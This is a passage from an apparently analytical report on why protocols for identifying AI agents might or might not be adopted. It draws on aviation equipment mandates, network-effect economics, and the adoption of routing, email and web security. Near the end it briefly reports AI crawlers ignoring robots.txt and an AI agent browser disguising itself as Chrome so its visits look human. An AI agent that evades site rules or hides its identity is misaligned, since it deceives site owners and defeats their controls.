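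The pilots have the stronger argument on safety. Owners accepted a duty to broadcast for one purpose, and each new use of the data gives them a reason to resist the next requirement or to switch the equipment off where they can. The same could happen with agents' IDs if shops that ask for them to prevent fraud later use them to set prices. But banning secondary uses would remove a cheap way to establish who owes a landing fee, which is a legitimate debt.

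### Did it take disasters?

Some of this history suggests that the government makes safety equipment compulsory only after people have died. The 1988 rule and the TCAS law fit this pattern fairly well, since the FAA proposed both within a year of the Cerritos collision and Congress acted four months later. The bills of 2025 and 2026 fit it better, because their supporters drafted them in response to one accident.

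The requirements of the 1970s and of 2010 do not fit the pattern of rules prompted by accidents, because the FAA planned both over several years and justified them by the needs of air traffic control. The 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, which killed 128 people and helped bring about the FAA, is a weak explanation for the early requirements. If an accident can explain a rule that came into force seventeen years later, almost any aviation rule can be attributed to one.

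The San Diego collision also fits this reading poorly. It killed more people than the Cerritos collision, but Congress didn't require TCAS until more than nine years after it, partly because the equipment wasn't ready. Piedmont Airlines first tested TCAS II on scheduled aircraft in 1981 and 1982, and the FAA was still correcting the design in 1988. The first finding in the law Congress eventually passed cited the number of near collisions, not any one accident.

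Accidents seem to have determined when Congress overrode the objections of those who would have to pay for the equipment, and how extensive its requirements were. They had less influence on which equipment Congress chose, because in each case engineers had already developed it and someone in government had already proposed requiring it.

### Did access to airspace do most of the work?

Another reading is that owners installed transponders because they wanted to fly in valuable airspace. Nearly every rule in this history required equipment only in certain airspace. An owner who stayed low and far from large airports could legally fly without a transponder in 1975, in 1990 and in 2020. The FAA relied on this in 1988, when it pointed out that pilots still waiting for equipment could fly around the affected areas. Similarly, foreign airlines that disliked the TCAS rule could either comply or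 stay out of US airspace.

Access only partly explains adoption, however. In 1988, about half the general aviation fleet still lacked full equipment under the older requirements, presumably because many owners could manage without the busiest airspace. They had to buy it when the FAA enlarged the airspace where it was compulsory. Adoption therefore depended on where the FAA drew the boundary. The FAA could draw a wide one only because Congress had told it to, and no airport could have imposed a 30-mile circle by itself.

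Resistance to the boundary was also strongest among pilots already based inside it. A pilot at a small airfield 25 miles from a large airport was not asking for any new access, but the 1988 rule came close to requiring that pilot to install a transponder or move. Two years later, the FAA suspended the rule around such airfields.

The view that equipment rules worked by controlling access to airspace fits TCAS least well for American airlines. They could not avoid the requirement by changing their domestic routes, so for them it was simply a legal duty. Controlling access also did not get the armed forces to broadcast, because the FAA had agreed to let them fly without doing so in the airspace where broadcasts mattered most.

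## Why adoption stalls or spreads under network effects

Telephones, unlike transponders, spread without a law requiring people to buy them, although a telephone is nearly useless to someone whose contacts don't have one. In 1974 Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, modelled why some such services take off and others never start. The practical question was how to launch a new service, such as video calling, when nobody wants to be the first user. Schmalensee (2011) reprints the paper in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* and credits it with laying the foundation for later research on network effects.

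### A model of who adopts

In a simple model, 100 developers of equal size each decide whether their agent will use a protocol with two-sided benefits. They differ in how much they would gain, represented by a number θ (theta) spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share *p* of the developers have adopted, an adopter can use the protocol in that share of its encounters, so its benefit is θ × *p*. Adopting costs every developer the same amount, *c*.

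If 1 represents $1,000 a year, a cost *c* of 0.16 is $160 a year. A developer with θ = 0.5 gains $400 a year when 80% have adopted, or $240 after the cost. When only 10% have adopted, it gains $50 and ends up $110 worse off than if it stayed out.

At any given *p*, adopting pays for developers whose θ is at least *c*/*p*, and they make up a share 1 − *c*/*p* of the total. Adoption stops changing when the share that wants the protocol equals the share that has it, so *p* = 1 − *c*/*p*. Multiplying by *p* and rearranging gives:

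*p*(1 − *p*) = *c*

The left side of the equation *p*(1 − *p*) = *c* is the benefit to the least keen adopter, whose θ is 1 − *p*. With *c* = 0.16, the equation holds at *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8. Adoption can also stay at zero, because a lone adopter has nobody to use the protocol with.

Suppose all developers reconsider once a month, based on the previous month's share. If adoption starts at 21%, it rises to 24%, 33%, 51%, 69% and 77%, then settles at 80%. If it starts at 19%, it falls to 16% and then to zero, because at that share even the keenest developer gains only about $158 from a protocol that costs $160. If it starts at 90%, it falls back to 80%. Zero and 80% are therefore stable, and 20% is the critical mass.

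| Cost per developer | Critical mass | Stable high outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | 10% | 90% |
| $160 | 20% | 80% |
| $210 | 30% | 70% |
| $240 | 40% | 60% |
| More than $250 | None | None |

Nobody seems to have measured θ or *c* for an agent protocol, so these percentages only illustrate the mechanism. The 20% is unrelated to the 25% tipping point in Centola's naming experiment, where people chose names that had recently matched their partners'.

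When the protocol costs each developer more than $250, adoption collapses from any starting point. At $260, 74 of the 100 developers would gain if everyone adopted, but the other 26 would drop out. The protocol would then be worth less to those who stayed, and more would leave until nobody was left. Yet if everyone had kept using it, the group as a whole would have been $24,000 a year better off than with no protocol.

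### How a stand-alone benefit starts adoption

Suppose the protocol's software also keeps a log that helps a developer find its own agent's mistakes. If this adds 0.2 to the adoption share in the formula, the benefit becomes θ(0.2 + *p*). A developer with θ = 1 gains $200 even if nobody else adopts, so everyone with θ above 0.8 adopts immediately, and adoption can spread without first reaching a critical mass. These first adopters make adoption worthwhile for others, and the share grows from 20% to 60%, then 80%, and settles at about 85%.

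A smaller stand-alone benefit still helps. If the log added only 0.1, nobody would adopt the protocol for the log alone, but the critical mass would fall from 20% to about 7%. Designers may therefore increase adoption more by adding one feature that is useful to a lone user than by improving what two adopters can do together.

### Two separate gaps

The total surplus is the sum of all adopters' benefits minus their costs. When the keenest share *p* of developers adopt, their average θ is 1 − *p*/2, and each gains its θ times *p*. Averaged over all 100 developers, the surplus is:

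*p*² − *p*³/2 − *cp*

Without the log, the surplus comes to 0.256 at 80% adoption and 0.34 at full adoption, or $25,600 and $34,000 a year for the whole group. About three-quarters of the possible surplus therefore depends on getting past the critical mass of 20%. The remaining $8,400 depends on the last fifth of developers, who stay out even when the protocol succeeds.

A developer with θ just below 0.2 stays out because its own benefit falls slightly short of the $160 cost of adopting. It ignores the benefit to the 80 adopters, whose agents could use the protocol in one more encounter out of every hundred. With an average θ of 0.6, each adopter would gain about $6 a year, or $480 in total, three times the cost of adopting.

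Full adoption would still hurt the 16 developers with θ below 0.16, who gain less than $160 even when everyone has adopted. Together they would lose $1,280 a year compared with staying out, while the other 84 would gain $9,680. The gainers could easily compensate the losers, but nothing in the model makes them do so.

### Paying the first adopters

A sponsor, such as a large marketplace, could close the first gap by paying the whole cost for just over 20 of the keenest developers, about $3,200 a year in total. Rohlfs warns that with this method "half measures are worse than useless". If the sponsor paid for 15 developers and then stopped, all of them would drop out, because at 15% adoption even the keenest gains only $150.

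Whom the sponsor pays also affects whether adoption spreads. Suppose it pays 30 developers with θ between 0.3 and 0.6. At 30% adoption, the protocol is worth adopting for anyone with θ above about 0.53, so the 40 keenest developers, who were not paid, now want to join. If they join before the payments end, adoption reaches 70% and continues to 80%. If the payments end first, about 23 recipients drop out and the effort fails. A sponsor that cannot tell which developers are keen should therefore keep paying until others have had time to react.

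Rohlfs also considers a low introductory price that rises as the service grows. In the example, each adopter could pay $2 for every percentage point of adoption, while the sponsor paid the rest of the $160. Developers with θ above 0.2 gain more than $2 per point, so they are better off adopting at every stage and have no reason to leave as the price rises. The sponsor's bill peaks at a rate of $3,200 a year, when there are 40 adopters, and falls to zero at 80% adoption.

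A sponsor can spend less by making each developer a different offer. It pays the first one nearly the full $160, so that adopting makes sense even if nobody follows. The tenth developer knows that nine others already have a reason to adopt, so it needs only about $70, and the twentieth needs almost nothing. The total is roughly $1,500. Economists call this "divide and conquer". *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines how much a sponsor loses when it has to offer everyone the same contract, or cannot count on participants to choose the outcome it prefers.

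Divide-and-conquer offers probably have to be public. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that they can arise when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and a participant that receives an unexpected offer does not change its beliefs about what the others received. The tenth developer will not accept $70 if it doubts that the first nine are getting enough to join. Making the offers public also exposes how unequal they are. *Contracting for Coordination* emphasises that such contracts are unequal, and in the example the most money goes to the developers that value the protocol most.

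### Insuring adopters against being alone

Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, treat early adoption as a public good, something that benefits others whether or not they contribute to it. They propose that instead of paying participants to adopt, a sponsor promise to compensate adopters if too few others join.

In the example, the sponsor could promise each adopter $160, minus $2 for every percentage point of adoption at the end of the year. A lone adopter would recover almost its whole cost. At 50% adoption each adopter would receive $60, and at 80% it would receive nothing. The sponsor would contribute the same amounts under the rising price, but under the promise it owes them only if adoption ends up low. Every developer with θ above 0.2 now does better by adopting, no matter what the others do, so eighty developers adopt and the sponsor pays nothing.

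*Multiple Equilibria* (Dybvig, 2023) compares the guarantee to deposit insurance. Depositors who know they will get their money back have no reason to join a bank run, so the insurer rarely has to pay. Either guarantee works only if people believe the guarantor has the money, and a start-up with a new protocol could hardly convince dozens of developers that it could cover their costs.

The sponsor also has to know roughly how much developers value the protocol and what adopting it costs them. If adopting cost $210, the promise above would be too small. Adoption would still have to pass a critical mass of about 7% to keep growing. Even if it did, it would settle at 73%, and the sponsor would owe each adopter about $14 every year.

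*A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities* (Park, 2003) considers a sponsor that knows the probability of each level of enthusiasm among participants, but not their actual level. The sponsor may lose money, but it can break even on average. In the scheme, every adopter pays a fixed fee, and the adopters share a fixed prize. With a fee of $100 and a prize of $8,000, each of 20 adopters would gain $300, before counting the cost and benefit of the protocol itself. With 80 adopters, the fees equal the prize. The sponsor loses $1,000 if 70 join and gains $1,000 if 90 join.

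No such scheme closes the second gap for free, because some of the last fifth would lose even under full adoption. If the sponsor knew every developer's θ, it could compensate the 16 losers for a total of $1,280 a year. If it had to pay everyone equally, it would need $160 for each of the 100 developers, or $16,000. The sponsor could not learn each θ just by asking, since every developer would have a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

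### Starting in one group

The calculations so far assume that every developer's agent is equally likely to meet every other agent. Rohlfs thought this unrealistic for telephones, because people mostly call a few contacts or members of their own group. If groups are entirely separate, each has its own critical mass.

In the earlier example of 1,000 agents divided among ten marketplaces, 100 adopters spread evenly would make up 10% of each marketplace, and the protocol would die out everywhere. If the same 100 were concentrated in three marketplaces, they would make up a third of each, and the protocol could take off in all three. A sponsor with little money could start with one marketplace, where it would need just over 20 adopters, or about 2% of all agents. Schmalensee notes that Facebook took this approach by launching first at universities.

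A group of just two users can sustain a service. Rohlfs suggests that much of the telephone's early success came from pairs who wanted to talk to each other, since it was already selling well when every telephone was on a private line. Two companies whose agents trade every day could likewise adopt a protocol together, even if no one else did. But such pairs don't necessarily lead to wider adoption, because a third company gains little from joining unless it deals with one of the first two.

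### Expectations and compatibility

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, gave expectations a larger role. In their model, buyers choose between competing networks before they know how large each will become. The analysis considers only outcomes in which buyers' predictions come true, but there can be more than one such outcome. If buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and this leads it to dominate.

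If the 100 developers all expect 80% adoption, 80 of them adopt immediately, but if they all expect 10%, none do. A credible announcement that a large company will support a protocol can therefore raise adoption before the company has written any code.

Katz and Shapiro also asked when firms will make their networks compatible. A firm with a large network or a strong reputation tends to resist compatibility, even when it would benefit society, because customers would no longer have to choose that firm's product to reach most other users. A firm with a small network tends to want compatibility, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth to society.

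The outcome also depends on who can act alone. All the firms involved have to agree on a common standard, so a large one can block it, but one firm can build an adapter by itself. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. Firms that dislike an adapter may go to court, as makers of video game consoles did in the 1980s.

Payments between firms can persuade a reluctant firm to join a standard. Katz and Shapiro found that even with these payments, firms may not choose full compatibility when society would benefit from it, because they cannot capture all of their users' gains.

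### Moving from an old protocol to a new one

Adoption is harder when a new protocol has to replace one that people already use. Suppose ten developers use an old protocol and will never switch, and one new developer arrives each month. A developer gains $10 a month from each partner on the old protocol, or $15 from each partner on the new one. The first newcomer can have ten partners on the old protocol, worth $100 a month, or none on the new one. Even if all later newcomers also chose the new protocol, the first newcomer's monthly gain would not match what it would have been if they had all joined the old one until the 21st month.

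A developer that arrived after 14 others had chosen the new protocol would immediately earn $210 a month there, compared with $100 on the old one, so everyone would like somebody else to go first. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) use the term excess inertia for users staying with an old standard when moving would be better overall. It happens because early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the transition costs. In 1985 they had shown that inertia is possible even when everyone would prefer to switch, if nobody is sure what the others want.

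The opposite mistake, excess momentum, is also possible. If newcomers all choose the new protocol for a year, each of the ten original developers still has nine partners, worth $90 a month. If the newcomers had joined the old protocol, each original developer would have had 21 partners, worth $210 a month. The newcomers don't take this loss into account, so they may move to a new standard when the total benefit is too small to justify it. Clements (2004), in *Inefficient Standard Adoption*, attributes both problems to each generation of users ignoring how its choice affects earlier and later ones.

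Because timing matters, temporary actions can have permanent effects. Farrell and Saloner show that a short price cut can permanently block a new standard, and that announcing a product before it is ready can decide which standard is adopted. A developer that expects a better protocol next month may put off adopting this month's. New agent specifications appear almost weekly, so that developer could keep waiting for a long time.

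Rivalry between the companies behind the standards can further delay adoption. In Rysman's model, companies that compete fiercely prefer to back different standards, even if sharing one would attract many more customers, and consumers may put off choosing. Removing one standard ends the delay, but this would help only if the remaining standard is good enough, which a regulator may find hard to judge early on.

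### How common is lock-in?

These models suggest that markets could often get stuck with a bad standard, or with none. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long disputed this. In 1990 they challenged the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, which others had called an inferior layout that survived only because typists had already learned it. They found the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout weak, and pointed to a 1956 US government test in which Dvorak showed no advantage.

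Liebowitz and Margolis also object that some supposed network effects only change prices. If more developers buy identity certificates and the price rises from $50 to $60, every other buyer pays $10 more, but the seller receives that $10, so nothing is wasted. They argue that ownership and contracts can resolve many of the remaining effects. In the model, the next adopter at 80% adoption brings the others a benefit of $480. A company that owned the network and could charge for that benefit would have reason to cover the newcomer's cost of $160.

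In their survey of this research, however, Farrell and Klemperer find that competition between incompatible products can end in a monopoly, after which other firms have trouble entering the market. Incompatibility is often more profitable even when it is inefficient, especially for a dominant firm, so firms probably choose it too often. Farrell and Klemperer favour using public policy carefully to promote compatibility.

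Schmalensee argues that lock-in is most likely when people buy expensive equipment that they keep for years, and much less likely when they can easily reverse their choice or use several networks at once. For example, MySpace had an early lead and strong network effects, yet Facebook overtook it. Many people also keep more than one video-calling program on the same computer.

By this test, software protocols should be easier to leave than aircraft equipment, which weakens the case for expecting lock-in among AI agents. Easy exit does less to address the worry that a useful protocol will never get started, because it doesn't create the first 20 adopters and it lets early ones give up sooner. Ownership doesn't solve this problem either if anyone can use an open protocol free of charge, because no company can collect the $480. Somebody then has to sponsor the first adopters for another reason.

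### What changes when the users are AI agents

Economists developed this theory mainly for people and companies buying telephones, computers and similar products. Agents change at least three of its assumptions.

A developer can add a protocol through a software update instead of buying equipment for every user. If that reduced the cost in the model from $160 to $40, the critical mass would fall to about 4% and the high outcome would rise to 96%. Zero adoption would still be stable, because paying even $40 for a protocol that nobody else uses is a loss. Programming may also be a smaller obstacle than the consequences of adoption. Perplexity's assistant risked losing access to Amazon's shop if it identified itself, and a software library would not reduce that risk.

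A few developers also make the adoption decision for millions of users. Suppose one company runs 40% of all agents, with an average θ of 0.5, and many small developers run the rest. If the company adopts alone, its agents can use the protocol with each other, and the average benefit is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or $200 per agent. That exceeds the $160 cost, so the company can start adoption by itself, and enough small developers follow to bring total adoption to about 89%. If the company stays out, adoption among the others falls to zero from any starting point. With these numbers, any company that runs more than 36% of agents can prevent lasting adoption by refusing to join.

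Such concentration is realistic, given that one product accounted for nearly half of agent traffic in June 2026. But a company that large may be able to coordinate its own agents privately. A public protocol would then help it only when its agents encounter other companies' agents, none of which use the protocol at first. The company might also want to keep its private network as an advantage. Katz and Shapiro expect large firms like this to resist compatibility.

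Agreement is easier when there are few decision-makers. Rohlfs doubted that a seller could easily get even six to eight people to make a joint purchase, but the largest agent developers have lawyers and standards staff who negotiate such agreements as part of their job. Even without an outside sponsor, each developer could avoid adopting the protocol alone by promising to adopt it only if the others do. A developer's interests may still differ from its users', because the developer pays for the protocol while the users may get most of the benefit.

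Software can translate between protocols, and the quality of the translation can determine whether a critical mass exists. Suppose two incompatible protocols each have 15% of developers, who together are the most enthusiastic 30%. Neither protocol can survive, because the most enthusiastic user gains only $150. A perfect translator would turn them into one network of 30%. The least enthusiastic adopter, with θ = 0.7, would then gain $210, and adoption would grow. If translated encounters were worth only half as much as direct ones, that adopter would gain $157.50, and both protocols would slowly die out.

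A translator between protocols can easily convert a request's format, but the conversion does not make an ambiguous request clearer and can invalidate the original signature. The translator can sign the new request itself, but the shop that receives it will then see the translator's identity instead of the agent's. A translator also cannot announce plans that an agent never stated, so it can connect two groups of adopters but not agents that use no protocol.

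## Incentives that raise adoption without a law

No central authority can order every network on the internet to adopt a new protocol, so security protocols have spread through persuasion, commercial pressure and conditions set by large companies. Those for routing, email and web encryption have existed long enough for researchers to compare adoption before and after somebody applied pressure.

### Secure routing in simulations

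*BGPsec* (2025), from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, counts more than 75,000 networks on the internet. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach and through which other networks. BGP doesn't check these announcements, so a network can receive traffic meant for others by claiming their addresses or a direct connection it doesn't have.

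Path signing would prevent false connections. Each network signs an announcement before passing it on, so the receiver can check the whole path. This works only if every network on the path has adopted it, so early adopters get almost no benefit.

*Let the Market Drive Deployment* (Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, 2011) proposed a way to make adopting signed internet routing profitable. Internet providers earn money by carrying their customers' traffic. If adopters chose the signed route whenever two routes were otherwise equally good, providers with signed routes would win traffic from those without. About 85% of networks have no customers of their own, and their providers would give them a light version that signs their own announcements without checking anyone else's.

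The researchers simulated this on a map of about 36,000 networks. They started with ten early adopters: five content companies, including Google and Facebook, and five very well-connected backbone networks. In each round, a provider adopted if it expected to carry at least 5% more customer traffic as a result. By the end, 85% of networks had adopted and 65% of paths were secure.

In one case, two providers offered the backbone network Sprint equally good routes to the same customer. One adopted path signing and took Sprint's traffic, and a few rounds later the other adopted it to win the traffic back. The second provider's total traffic rose to 125% of its starting level, then fell back to about that level as more competitors adopted. Providers that never adopted lost 13% of their traffic on average, so avoiding a loss was the reason many late adopters joined.

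The result depends on low adoption costs. When a provider needed 50% more traffic to justify adopting, even 200 well-connected early adopters brought in only 53% of networks, nearly all of them customers running the light version. In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, Bush (2011) also objected to the assumption that providers prefer routes through paying customers. Several of the largest providers had preferred routes through peers, networks they exchange traffic with for free, for decades.

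In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) examined how much protection partial adoption of path signing would give. They simulated an attacker that uses ordinary unsigned BGP to falsely claim a direct connection to its victim, and assumed that networks already checked who was entitled to announce each address. Even without path signing, at least 60% of networks on average sent their traffic to the right place, largely because the false route was usually longer than the true one.

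Adopters cannot refuse unsigned routes without losing contact with everyone who hasn't adopted. The protection therefore depends on how they rank a signed route against an unsigned one that is cheaper or shorter.

| Priority given to a signed route | Operators who would choose this | Largest possible gain in protection | Gain for 17 content companies at about 50% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above cost and length | 10% | About 40 points | 26 points |
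| Below cost, above length | 20% | 29 points | 9.4 points |
| Below cost and length | 41% | 15 points | 4 points |

The second column comes from a survey of 100 network operators, some of whom did not answer. The gains are increases in the percentage of networks that avoid the attacker, and those in the last column are minimums.

When security has either of the two lower priorities, an attacker can make an adopter abandon a valid signed route for a false unsigned one that is cheaper or shorter. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack. It works because adopters accept unsigned routes, which they must do to reach non-adopters.

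Together, the two simulations show that an incentive can spread adoption widely through a network and still leave it nearly as easy to attack. The tie-breaking rule that spread adoption in the first simulation is the one in the bottom row of the table, where adoption protects least. The 2011 proposal also recruited the largest backbone networks early. When all 13 of these adopted, along with those of their customers that had no customers of their own, adopters made up about 20% of all networks, but protection rose by less than 0.2 points under either of the lower priorities.

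### Routing security today

Path signing became a standard in 2017. By 2025, according to APNIC, nobody used it in production and no known hardware router supported it. The reasons include the computation it requires and the lack of benefit for early adopters.

A simpler protection has spread much further. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed authorization naming the network allowed to announce the block. Other networks can then filter out announcements that contradict it. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3% of IPv4 routes had a valid authorization in February 2026, up about six percentage points from a year earlier. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* gives 67% for July.

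Filtering lags well behind, with support at only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points. Publishing an authorization takes little effort and carries little risk, whereas an operator that filters may cut off legitimate traffic because of someone else's mistake. As with ADS-B Out and ADS-B In, many participants send information that others are not equipped to use.

The low figure for filtering understates the protection, because the networks that filter include the most important ones, and these few central networks protect many others that do not filter. SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly*, from the registry for Dutch domain names, reports that all backbone providers and major internet providers now filter, which makes adoption by small networks less important. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* finds that routes that contradict an authorization rarely reach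 more than a third of the internet.

Publication is also concentrated in a few organisations. China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after its national registry began publishing authorizations for the country's large providers. A single authorization grew from 69 entries to 19,975. This is weak evidence for voluntary incentives, because the registry is a state body and its decision may have worked like an order. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) estimated in *ru-RPKI-ready* that action by ten organisations could raise global coverage by 7% for the older address type and 19% for the newer one.

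*Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) lists education, outreach and service providers' requirements alongside the recent growth in adoption. Nobody has separated their effects, and adopting was also getting easier as registries improved their tools.

Engineers have designed a replacement for path signing that is more useful at low adoption. Under ASPA, each network publishes a list of the providers it buys service from, and other networks reject paths that contradict the list. A network announcing a false path then has to make it longer, which attracts less traffic. *Securing BGP ASAP* (Furuness, Morris and colleagues) found in simulations that ASPA gave significant protection under partial adoption, even when the largest backbone networks did not adopt it. APNIC (2026) reports that only about 0.5% of networks had published a list around the start of 2026, but that all five regional registries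 should support the lists by the end of the year. Whether ASPA spreads faster than path signing will be a good test of how much design affects adoption.

### Email authentication

Email also began without any check on who sent a message. A fraudster can put a bank's address in the "from" line. DMARC lets a domain's owner publish instructions to deliver messages that fail authentication, treat them as spam or reject them. These instructions have no effect unless the receiving mail service follows them.

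*Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) reported an adoption rate of 4.6% and argued that DMARC and similar protocols needed outside incentives to reach critical mass. The largest mail services later supplied such an incentive. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending their users 5,000 or more messages a day would have to authenticate those messages and publish a DMARC policy. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, its requirement took effect in February 2024, with stricter enforcement, including permanent rejections, from November 2025. Microsoft introduced similar requirements in May 2025.

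| Date | Domains examined | Share with a DMARC policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Top 1 million | 5.1% |
| 2022 | Top 1 million | 11.9% |
| May 2023 | Top 1 million | 22.6% |
| 2023 | Top 1.8 million | 29% |
| 2025 | Top 1.8 million | 47.7% |
| Early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | 52.1% |

The first three figures come from *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025). The others come from a series by EasyDMARC (2026), which sells DMARC services, with the count for 2023 taken from DMARC Report (2026).

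Adoption clearly rose after Google and Yahoo's announcement, but it was already rising fast. It grew by almost 11 points between 2022 and May 2023, before the announcement. In the later series it grew by about 19 points over roughly two years, which is no faster, though the comparison is rough because the lists of domains differ. But Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, finds a distinct step in daily data after the 2024 rules, which suggests that the rules brought some adoption forward.

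Message counts are stronger evidence than domain counts, because the rules applied to heavy senders and a domain count weights a tiny company the same as a large retailer. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures of 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, and 265 billion fewer in 2024. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports a 75% drop in unauthenticated messages after an earlier rule that required only some form of authentication. Google both made the rules and counted the results, but the drops are plausible because senders who didn't comply risked their mail not arriving.

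The new policies often protect nobody. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the mail services accept even a policy telling receivers to take no action. Berezin found that 458,467 of the top million domains had a DMARC policy in July 2026, but only 46.9% of those told receivers to quarantine or reject every failing message. The most common policy, used by 58,064 domains, contains only the version number and the instruction to do nothing.

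Senders did only what Google and Yahoo required. In 2017, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and move to rejecting email that failed its checks. Adoption among those agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). That order had legal force and covered a small, known group, so its results are not a fair measure of what Google could have achieved. But Google and Yahoo could have set a date for stricter policies, and they chose a minimum that almost any sender could meet.

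Senders do most of the work, since they must find every service that sends mail on their behalf and configure it correctly. Recipients and their mail services benefit from having less forged mail to deal with. A domain owner also benefits if its policy is strict enough to stop others from using its name.

### Web encryption

Encryption prevents anyone between a browser and a website from reading or changing the pages. To offer encryption, the site needs a certificate, which the browser checks. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card details. In July 2018, it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

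According to Mozilla, about 46% of page loads in its Firefox browser were encrypted at the end of 2016, 67% a year later and 77% at the end of 2018. The fastest growth came before Chrome labelled every unencrypted page. Site owners knew the wider label was coming and may have acted early, so this timing doesn't rule out an effect.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, also began issuing free certificates in late 2015 and provided software to install and renew them automatically. Many hosting companies then turned encryption on for all their customers. Google had said in 2014 that its search engine would slightly favour encrypted sites. The label gave site owners a reason to encrypt while the cost was falling towards zero, so the effects can't be separated using the figures.

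Encryption was also an easier case than most agent protocols. Nearly every browser already supported it, so a site that adopted it could immediately protect most of its visits, whether or not other sites did the same. Browser makers could tell with certainty which sites had not adopted it. A visible warning was embarrassing enough for a shop or a bank that browser makers did not have to block those sites.

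### What happens when nobody enforces a request

A website can publish a file called robots.txt, which specifies which automated visitors may fetch which pages. A crawler can read the file with almost no effort and usually faces no consequences for ignoring it. The file has worked for decades with search engines, which depend on the goodwill of the sites they list.

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit sells websites a way to charge bots, so it benefits if voluntary rules like robots.txt look ineffective.

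The increase could have happened even if bots did not become less obedient. Suppose a crawler ignores the file everywhere and divides its requests evenly among 100 sites. If the number of sites that forbid it rises from 10 to 40, the share of its requests that break a rule rises from 10% to 40%, although the crawler hasn't changed. Sites were becoming stricter at the time, and TollBit counted a 336% rise over a year in the number of sites that block or redirect AI bots.

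The figure may also leave out some bots that break the rules. Perplexity's Comet browser presents itself as Chrome and sends requests from the user's computer, so its agent's visits look human in a site's records. Perplexity and some other developers also argue that robots.txt is meant for crawlers, not for agents that fetch a page at a user's request.

The file still seems to influence some crawlers. Only 13.5% of Asia-Pacific sites in TollBit's network forbade OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 52.5% of American ones, and the Asia-Pacific sites received over three times as many AI requests. The pattern is not consistent, however, since European sites forbade the crawler slightly less often than American sites yet received 27% fewer requests.

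### The levers now used on AI agents

Verified-bot lists are the most direct reward for identification. Cloudflare, for example, keeps a list of automated visitors it recognises, and its customers can let these through while challenging others. To be listed, an operator must apply and maintain a stable identity. Its agents then meet fewer obstacles, and websites don't have to investigate each visitor themselves. Some adoption followed in 2026, when Google, Amazon and Meta signed some of their agent traffic. They may have been responding to the lists, preparing for agent payments or trying to prevent impersonation.

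Looser rate limits for signed agents give a lone adopter an advantage that its customers would notice. Suppose a shop lets unsigned visitors open ten pages a minute and signed agents sixty. An agent that compares sixty products needs six minutes without a signature and one minute with it. The agent's operator pays for signing, and the shop pays for the extra traffic, so the shop has to expect enough additional sales or less abuse to justify the expense. Evidence that operators have started signing because of such limits is hard to find.

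Paid crawling lets websites charge crawlers for access. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains. It also started testing a system in which a site sets a price per request and a paying crawler must sign its requests so that Cloudflare knows whom to bill. AI companies bear the cost and may pass it on to users. Publishers and the companies that run the payment system gain.

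In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear credit Cloudflare's controls with creating the scarcity that led to a market with more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies. But they count agreements from 2023 onwards, two years before Cloudflare changed its default, and copyright lawsuits gave AI companies another reason to sign. TollBit's figures show that bots ran into its paywall about 360% more often in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, but this means that more sites were asking for money, not that more bots were paying.

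Charging can also discourage operators from identifying their crawlers with a signature if disguised crawlers get in free. TollBit itself reports that publishers' controls helped push developers towards browsers run by software, and that some outside services advertise that they can defeat bot detection. Charging raises adoption only if the site can also keep out most crawlers that don't pay.

Google is a harder case for publishers. Weiss and colleagues estimate that it supplies about 88% of websites' referral traffic. Google also uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a site that blocks the crawler to protect its content from AI may disappear from search results. Cloudflare competes with Google in some markets and has its own reasons to complain, but a site that depends on Google for visitors still has little power over its crawler.

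Card networks control a means of payment, which every shopping agent eventually needs. Visa and Mastercard have introduced schemes in which an agent identifies itself to the shop and pays with credentials tied to a particular user's permission. Developers, shops and banks have to change their software to take part, but shops gain better evidence of who authorised an order, and the card networks keep agents' purchases on their systems. Large companies have joined the schemes, but it isn't clear from this how many purchases go through them.

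An agent can still avoid such a scheme by typing the user's card number into an ordinary payment form. The card networks could make this less attractive by changing who pays for fraud. In October 2015, they made US shops without chip readers generally liable for losses from counterfeit chip cards. A similar rule for agents would give shops a reason to ask for identification, even if no agent developer wanted to provide it.

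### The objection to private gatekeepers

If these incentives work, a few infrastructure companies may decide which agents can act on the web. Weiss and colleagues report that more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most visited sites use Cloudflare's network. Nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also customers. Cloudflare therefore sells protection to websites and services to the companies whose agents visit them. It also sets the default for websites whose owners make no choice.

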